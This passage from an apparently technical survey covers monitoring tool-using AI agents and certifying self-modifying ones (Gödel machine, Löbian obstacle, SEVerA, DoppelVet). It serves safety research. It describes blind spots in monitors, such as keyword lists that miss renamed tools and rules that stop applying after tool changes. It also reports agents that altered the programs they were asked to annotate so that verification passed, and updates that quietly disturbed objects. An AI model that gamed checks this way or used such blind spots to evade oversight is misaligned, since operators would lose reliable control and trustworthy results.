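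Kekatos and colleagues did not run any agents, so they did not measure how often a blocking monitor would have kept an agent from completing its task. The 29.3% rate is only a rough substitute, because an agent might complete a task another way after the monitor blocks a call. Kekatos and colleagues consider the general rules suitable for selecting runs for human review, but not for blocking calls. Blocking would also come too late or not at all in some attacks. The monitor raised an alarm before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, only at that call in 17.7%, and never in 29.9%.

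### When the tools change under the monitor

All of these designs need someone to describe the tools in advance, but they differ in what happens when the operator adds a tool during a run.

| System | What someone fixes in advance | What happens to an added tool |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeLoT | A list of allowed tools, and the plan | The current plan doesn't use it |
| Agent-C | The set of tools, and rules that name them | No existing rule mentions it |
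| ToolGate | A contract for each tool | It needs its own contract, and the others stay as they are |
| AgentLTL | The specification | Constraints that name other tools don't cover it |
| Offline study | Keywords that identify risky tools | The monitor notices it only if its name contains a keyword |

Kamath and colleagues state that the set of tools is fixed, and CaMeLoT likewise checks plans against a fixed vocabulary. Elkoussy and Perez leave specifications that change during a run to future work, but they found that training a small model on the compliance score raised its accuracy from 23.1% to 61.5% on 39 tasks with tool names absent from its training. This shows that a model can handle new names, but the monitor still needs constraints that use them. Tools are easiest to add in ToolGate because its contracts are separate, and a postcondition may also reveal that an existing tool now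 returns a different kind of result.

A monitor that classifies tools by keywords in their names can easily miss one. The keyword list in the offline study classifies `book_room` as a payment because the name contains `book_`, but `reserve_room` matches nothing. `send_mail` also matches nothing, because the list contains `send_email`. Kekatos and colleagues count 136 attacks in STAC that end with an action outside all five classes, such as a calendar change.

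A safer default is to block every tool that the specification doesn't mention. One form of property in CaMeLoT permits only the side effects a user requested, which would have this result if its vocabulary included the new tool. The drawback is that the assistant can't use `book_room` until someone has reviewed it, even if the user needs a room now.

Withdrawing a tool causes different problems. Suppose an Agent-C rule requires the assistant to call `release_room` at some point after `hold_room`, and the operator withdraws `release_room`. The solver's formulas do not represent withdrawals, so the solver would still accept a continuation that calls `release_room` and let the assistant hold a room. A plan that CaMeLoT has approved can become outdated in the same way. Before each step, the operator could compare the current tool list with the one used for verification and ask for a new plan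 if they differ.

Even a check made immediately before a call can be out of date by the time the call runs. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the tools' data, but a colleague may book the room between the agent's check and its booking. The booking server can prevent this by checking availability and making the booking as one indivisible operation.

When an instruction changes, the operator also has to decide how much of the past the new monitor should read. Suppose the assistant mails one participant at step 1, the user approves the final time at step 2, and the rule "never send before approval of the final time" replaces an older rule at step 3. If the new monitor reads the run from the beginning, it reports a violation at step 1, when the rule wasn't yet in force. If it starts at step 3, it misses the approval at step 2 and wrongly reports the next mail as a violation. The modeller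 can avoid both errors by evaluating the formula "always ((sent and new rule in force) → approved earlier)" over the whole run.

For this to work, the record of the run must show which rule was in force at each step. Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields that future benchmarks should record for every event, including the time, the tool, the approval and the state before and after. None of the fields is specifically for the current instructions or tool list, so the modeller would have to include these in the recorded state.

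## What can be guaranteed when an agent is changed repeatedly or changes itself?

A record of the run can show which rule was in force at each step, but not whether a change to the assistant improved it. This matters more when changes are frequent, especially when an agent rewrites its own prompts, tools or stored procedures. Each change that is kept affects later tasks and later changes. The strictest safeguard is to require the agent to prove that a change is useful before making it.

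### Rewriting only after a proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design, the *Gödel machine*, in 2003. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher, which run side by side. The searcher works from axioms that describe the computer, the machine's own starting code, the known properties of the environment, and a utility u, which is the total reward the machine can expect during the rest of its life. It looks for a new program together with a proof that

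u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the present code and continue searching).

When the proof searcher finds such a proof, the machine switches to the new program, which may replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

The proof shows that switching now is better than continuing the search, even counting the chance of finding a better rewrite later. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the utility.

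The machine will miss some useful rewrites because any consistent theory with enough arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The lack of suitable axioms is a more practical obstacle. To prove that a new language model would arrange more meetings, the scheduling assistant would need axioms describing how the model responds to every prompt and how users react. Nobody has such axioms, and without them the machine would probably never rewrite itself.

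### Why an agent can't simply trust its own proofs

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem that remains even with perfect axioms, in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). Suppose an agent takes an action only if it has proved in a theory T that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule. The successor will meet situations that the agent can't foresee, so the agent can't check each of its actions in advance. It would like to argue as follows:

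1. The successor will take an action b only if it has proved in T that b is safe.
2. If T proves that b is safe, then b is safe.
3. Therefore, any action that the successor takes is safe.

The agent has to prove the second step in T as well. Let □φ mean "T proves φ". T must then prove □safe(b) → safe(b) for every action b the successor might take. But by Löb's theorem (1955), if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. The agent can therefore prove the second step only for actions that T already proves safe. If T proved □φ → φ for every statement φ, it would prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the *Löbian obstacle*.

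To prove the theorem, assume that T proves □φ → φ. Gödel's method for constructing self-referring sentences gives a sentence ψ such that T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

1. If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ. It can confirm its own proof of ψ, so it proves □ψ and hence φ. T can formalise this whole argument, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
2. Combining this with the assumption, T proves □ψ → φ.
3. This is the right-hand side of the equivalence for ψ, so T proves ψ.
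4. T can confirm this proof, so it proves □ψ. By step 2, it then proves φ.

The obstacle prevents an agent from accepting a successor on the grounds that the successor's proofs are sound. The agent can still accept a successor whose possible actions it has checked directly.

### Ways round the obstacle and what they cost

One solution is to give each successor a weaker theory. T₀ is the weakest, and each Tₙ₊₁ is Tₙ plus the assumption that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent that uses T₁₀ can accept a successor that uses T₉. But the tenth successor uses T₀ and can't accept another one on the same grounds, so an assistant that changes every hour would run out of theories within a day.

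Logicians have also constructed endless sequences of theories in which each trusts the next, but this trust can't cover every kind of goal, as Yudkowsky's *procrastination paradox* shows. Suppose an agent must eventually press a button, and each version of the agent fully trusts the next. The first version reasons that the next will act only if it has proved that the button will eventually be pressed, so the first version can safely wait. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed, although each version has "proved" that it will be. Assume-guarantee contracts fail similarly when two components each wait for the other.

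Another approach uses probability instead of proof. Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Bárász showed in 2013 that an agent can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities with arbitrarily small error. This comes close to self-trust, but their proof shows only that such an assignment exists and doesn't give a way to compute it.

In practice, the easiest solution is to keep the checker outside the part of the agent that changes. A verifier that the operator trusts can check each new version, and no version has to prove that the verifier is sound. However, the agent can't improve the verifier, and the guarantee is only as good as the operator's reasons for trusting it.

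### A contract for each call to the language model

Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, use an outside verifier of this kind for agents that learn. A language model called the planner writes an agent as a program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The program may itself call language models, but only inside a wrapper that gives each call a contract, as ToolGate does for tools. Each call proceeds as follows:

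1. The wrapper asks the model for an output and tests the postcondition.
2. If the output fails, the wrapper tells the model which conditions it broke and asks again, up to a fixed number of attempts (five in the experiments).
3. If every attempt fails, the wrapper runs a fallback program that contains no language model. The verifier has already proved that this program meets the postcondition.

The contract holds whatever the model does, because the wrapper returns either an output that passed the test or the fallback's output. The test is reliable because a postcondition may use only functions the computer can evaluate and may not contain "for all" or "there exists".

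The verifier then uses these contracts to prove properties of the whole agent program. The proof doesn't depend on the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so further training can't invalidate it. For the scheduling assistant, a contract could require the model to return either a room that the calendar shows as free or the answer "ask the user". The fallback would always return "ask the user".

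The guarantee isn't enough by itself, since an assistant that always falls back on asking the user is safe but nearly useless. Banerjee and colleagues therefore train the model to satisfy the contracts itself, as well as to do the task. They also prove that if a verified fallback exists and the reward always favours outputs that meet the specification, some guarded program gets at least as much reward as the unguarded model.

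The table gives success rates in percent. The figures in brackets show how often an agent broke the specification when the planner searched for programs without constraints. SEVerA had no violations.

| Task | Best existing method | Search without constraints | SEVerA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding proof annotations, HumanEvalDafny | 86.9 | 84.8 (5.1) | 97.0 |
| Adding proof annotations, DafnyBench | 81.6 | 79.2 (7.9) | 89.1 |
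| Customer service, retail | 42.2 | 49.4 (10.3) | 53.6 |
| Customer service, airline | 39.4 | 44.7 (25.5) | 52.6 |
| Turning word problems into formulas | 44.7 | Not tested | 66.0 |

In the annotation tasks, a violation usually meant that the agent had altered the program it was supposed to annotate, which can make verification easier. In the customer-service tasks, the specification came from Agent-C, the system described earlier that checks each tool call against temporal rules. Agent-C is also the best existing method in those two rows.

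Some of these tests are small. Setting aside tasks for training and examples left 38 airline tasks, of which SEVerA solved 20 and Agent-C solved 15. The fallback produced the final output on 21.6% of runs of these tasks. Only the word problems tested whether a language model can keep learning under contracts. Training raised the model's accuracy from 25 to 31 of 47 problems (53.2% to 66.0%). Banerjee and colleagues couldn't train the closed model they used for the annotations, and training on long customer-service conversations was too expensive.

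The proof also rests on assumptions that SEVerA doesn't check. The user must describe the library functions correctly, and these functions must always finish and have no side effects. The tool that translates Dafny into Python must preserve the program's meaning. `book_room` has a side effect, so a contract can cover the call that the assistant proposes but not what the server then does. The proof still holds after training, but any program that uses a newly added tool needs a new proof.

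### Repeated tests let harmful updates through

A contract can rule out certain outputs, but the operator has to try the old and new prompts on sample tasks to learn whether the new one makes the assistant better at arranging meetings. A harmful update may still do well on those tasks by luck.

Suppose 20 harmful updates arrive one after another, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing its test. The chance that the operator rejects them all is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, so the chance that at least one gets through is about 64%.

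To keep this probability at or below 5%, the operator can divide the 5% among the tests. The chance of at least one mistake is at most the sum of the separate chances, even if the tests aren't independent, so each of 20 tests can have a 0.25% chance of a mistake. If nobody knows how many updates will come, test number k can have a share of 0.05/(k(k + 1)). The first test then gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the twentieth 0.012%, and the shares never add up to more than 5%.

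The same problem arises within a single test if the operator checks the results after every task and stops as soon as they look good. An ordinary 5% test limits the error rate to 5% only if the sample size is chosen in advance. If the operator keeps checking, even a worthless update will eventually seem significant.

An *anytime-valid* test allows the operator to stop at any moment. It can be described as a bet against the hypothesis that the update is no improvement. The operator starts with a stake of 1 and places bets that make no profit on average if the hypothesis is true. Let Eₜ be the stake after t tasks. Ville's inequality, from 1939, says that if the hypothesis is true, then

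Pr(Eₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

To see why, suppose the operator stops as soon as the stake reaches 1/α, or after n tasks if it never does. The bets make no profit on average, so the average final stake is at most 1. Since the stake is never negative, the probability that it reaches 1/α within n tasks is at most α. This bound is the same for every n, so it also holds without a time limit.

Suppose the operator counts only tasks on which exactly one of the two versions succeeds. If the update is not an improvement, the new version wins each of these with probability at most ½. The operator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 when the new version wins and by 0.5 when it loses. The operator accepts the update when the stake reaches 20, which corresponds to α = 0.05. Eight wins in a row are enough, because 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6.

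These bets are too large for a small improvement: if the new version wins 60% of the time, the stake tends to shrink. With multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8, the stake tends to grow, but it takes about 150 tasks to reach 20. If the operator allows each of 20 updates only a 0.25% chance of error, the stake has to reach 400, which takes about 300 tasks. An operator who wants to make many small changes safely therefore needs many test tasks.

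### Certificates for agents that change themselves

Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds such tests into an agent called SEA. The language model stays fixed, and SEA may change only its *harness* (which includes the prompts, tools and memory around the model) and a small adapter that chooses among short strategy instructions. Each change has to pass a gate outside the agent. The gate records a certificate with its decision and how much of a fixed error budget it has spent. The decision may be that no acceptable solution was found.

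The gate for changes to the harness builds on the Statistical Gödel Machine of Wu and colleagues (2025), which replaces the proof required by Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with statistical evidence. The gate treats an accepted change as irreversible, so it limits the chance of wrongly accepting even one. Limiting the share of accepted changes that are wrong would be more lenient and would suit changes that are easy to undo.

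The guarantees behind these methods usually assume that the learner doesn't influence its data or its evaluator, but a self-changing agent may influence both. According to Sengupta, the proof of a guarantee then no longer applies, though its conclusion may still be true. For example, Perdomo and colleagues showed in 2020 that repeated retraining still converges if each update shifts the data only a little. Sengupta derives no new bounds and leaves it as an open conjecture whether the guarantees hold in a loop like SEA's.

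SEA's experiments also don't show whether the certificates keep harmful changes out. On 52 software-repair tasks, SEA's additions raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with GLM 5.2 and from 29 to 34 with a GPT model. But each result comes from a single run, and the live system left out the gate for changes to the harness because running it took too long.

### When is a changed harness better overall?

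An agent that learns from its failures may get worse at tasks it used to do well. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works out how much the agent has to gain on failed tasks to offset these losses. The language model is again fixed, and each task gives a reward between 0 and 1. J(A) is agent A's average reward over the tasks that users bring. A change from A to A′ is worth adopting if J(A′) > J(A).

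Let Z be the old agent's failure rate. The same task may succeed on one attempt and fail on another, so the theory assigns tasks to the failed and successful groups in proportion to how often the old agent fails or succeeds at them. Let L be the average gain on the failed group multiplied by Z, and let D be the average size of the change on the successful group, counting gains and losses alike. If D is at most δ, then

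J(A′) − J(A) ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ.

The right-hand side counts every change on the successful group as a loss. Suppose the assistant fails 30% of tasks and an update raises its average reward on those tasks by 0.4, so L = 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. If the average change on the successful group is at most 0.1, the overall gain is at least 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.05.

The operator can only estimate L, D and Z from sample tasks, so the acceptance rule also subtracts the possible estimation errors. In the example, if each estimate may be off by 0.02, the guaranteed gain falls from 0.05 to about 0.014. The theory bounds the probability of accepting an update whose true gain is smaller than the guaranteed gain. If these probabilities add up to at most β over a series of updates, the total improvement is at least the sum of the guaranteed gains with probability at least 1 − β. This holds even if later updates depend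 on earlier ones, but the operator must collect new reference data after each change.

The rule can reject every update to an agent that is already good. Suppose the assistant has an average reward of 0.95 and fails 5% of the time. No update can add more than 0.05, but with δ = 0.1 the rule requires L to exceed 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. Cai and colleagues offer a second rule that can accept further improvements because it subtracts only measured losses on the successful group. But smaller gains are harder to detect, and Cai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any reliable rule needs a number of test runs that grows at least in proportion to 1/(1 − J(A)).

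An experiment with data-science programming problems showed how cautious such rules can be. Three methods generated 288 candidate updates in total, and validation on 48 tasks accepted only two. In later tests on separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of each method's candidates appeared to meet the target, though with wide margins of error. One rejected candidate had an estimated L of 0.146, above the required 0.05, but its lower confidence limit was 0.038. Further runs gave evidence that this candidate did improve performance on the later test tasks.

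The main theorems assume that the distribution of tasks doesn't depend on the agent, but this assumption is easy to violate. Once the assistant can book rooms, users may ask it to organise whole conferences, and its average reward may fall even though it has improved on every old task. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so replacing a fraction d of the tasks can lower the average reward by up to d. A guaranteed gain of 0.05 on the old tasks therefore doesn't guarantee a higher average if more than 5% of the tasks change. Cai and colleagues give a correction for users who respond to the agent, but the operator can use it only if they can limit the size of this response before deployment.

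An average can also hide serious losses. With δ = 0.1, an update could pass even if the updated agent failed every task in a group that makes up less than a tenth of the previously successful tasks. The theory includes stricter conditions to protect such groups, but testing them takes more data.

### Updates that look the same to the verifier

Some harm doesn't affect the reward. If two updates produce identical results on everything a verifier measures, it must make the same decision about both, whatever its threshold. Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *DoppelVet*, call such updates *verifier-equivalent*. In one of their simulated environments, the agent completed the task with the same reward and in the same number of steps under each of four updates, but under two of them it also disturbed an object it was supposed to leave alone.

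DoppelVet looks at what the agent does as well as at its score, before a new program or stored memory takes effect:

1. It searches for an alternative update with exactly the same verifier results as the proposed one but visibly different behaviour. If it finds none, it leaves the agent unchanged.
2. It runs both updates from copies of the same state and asks a language model whether the proposed update is riskier than the alternative. It asks twice, with the order reversed, and averages the scores.
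3. It applies fixed rules, then accepts or rejects the update or makes no decision. It also saves the old state so that the operator can restore it.

Duan and colleagues tested nine language models as judges, with and without the comparison. They measured the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen harmful update a higher risk score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 0.5. The comparison raised the average from 0.762 to 0.940 on programs for simple grid worlds, and from 0.681 to 0.826 on memories for customer-service agents. The strongest judges had little room to improve on the grid worlds, where Claude Opus 5 went from 0.994 to 0.996.

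The customer-service test compared an agent with the new memory to the same agent without memory, and used only comparison runs already known to be safe. The judge's task was therefore easier than it would be in deployment, where the alternative may be harmful too. Duan and colleagues note that preferring one update to another doesn't show that either is safe.

In another experiment, 464 grid-world programs updated themselves ten times. With the original verifier, 30.39% of the programs were at some point less safe than at the start. The figure was 6.68% with four separate judges who never saw an alternative, and 0.43%, or two programs, with DoppelVet. DoppelVet still accepted 89.58% of the safe updates it was offered. This is strong evidence for these small environments, but a measured rate isn't a bound like those from Ville's inequality, and the rate could be higher with other updates.

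The results for stored memories in new conversations are much weaker. Memories chosen by DoppelVet led to rule violations in 34 of 176 conversations, compared with 40 for the original verifier. In the 24 cases where the two available memories led to different numbers of violations, DoppelVet chose the safer one 16 times and the original verifier 11 times. In a separate test with six pairs of memories, DoppelVet chose the safer one five times, which could easily be chance.

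DoppelVet also needs an environment that it can copy and restart. For the scheduling assistant, the operator would have to provide a test calendar, a booking server that doesn't charge anyone, and a mail server that delivers nothing. If a test server behaves differently from the real one, two updates that look equally safe in the comparison may not be equally safe in use.
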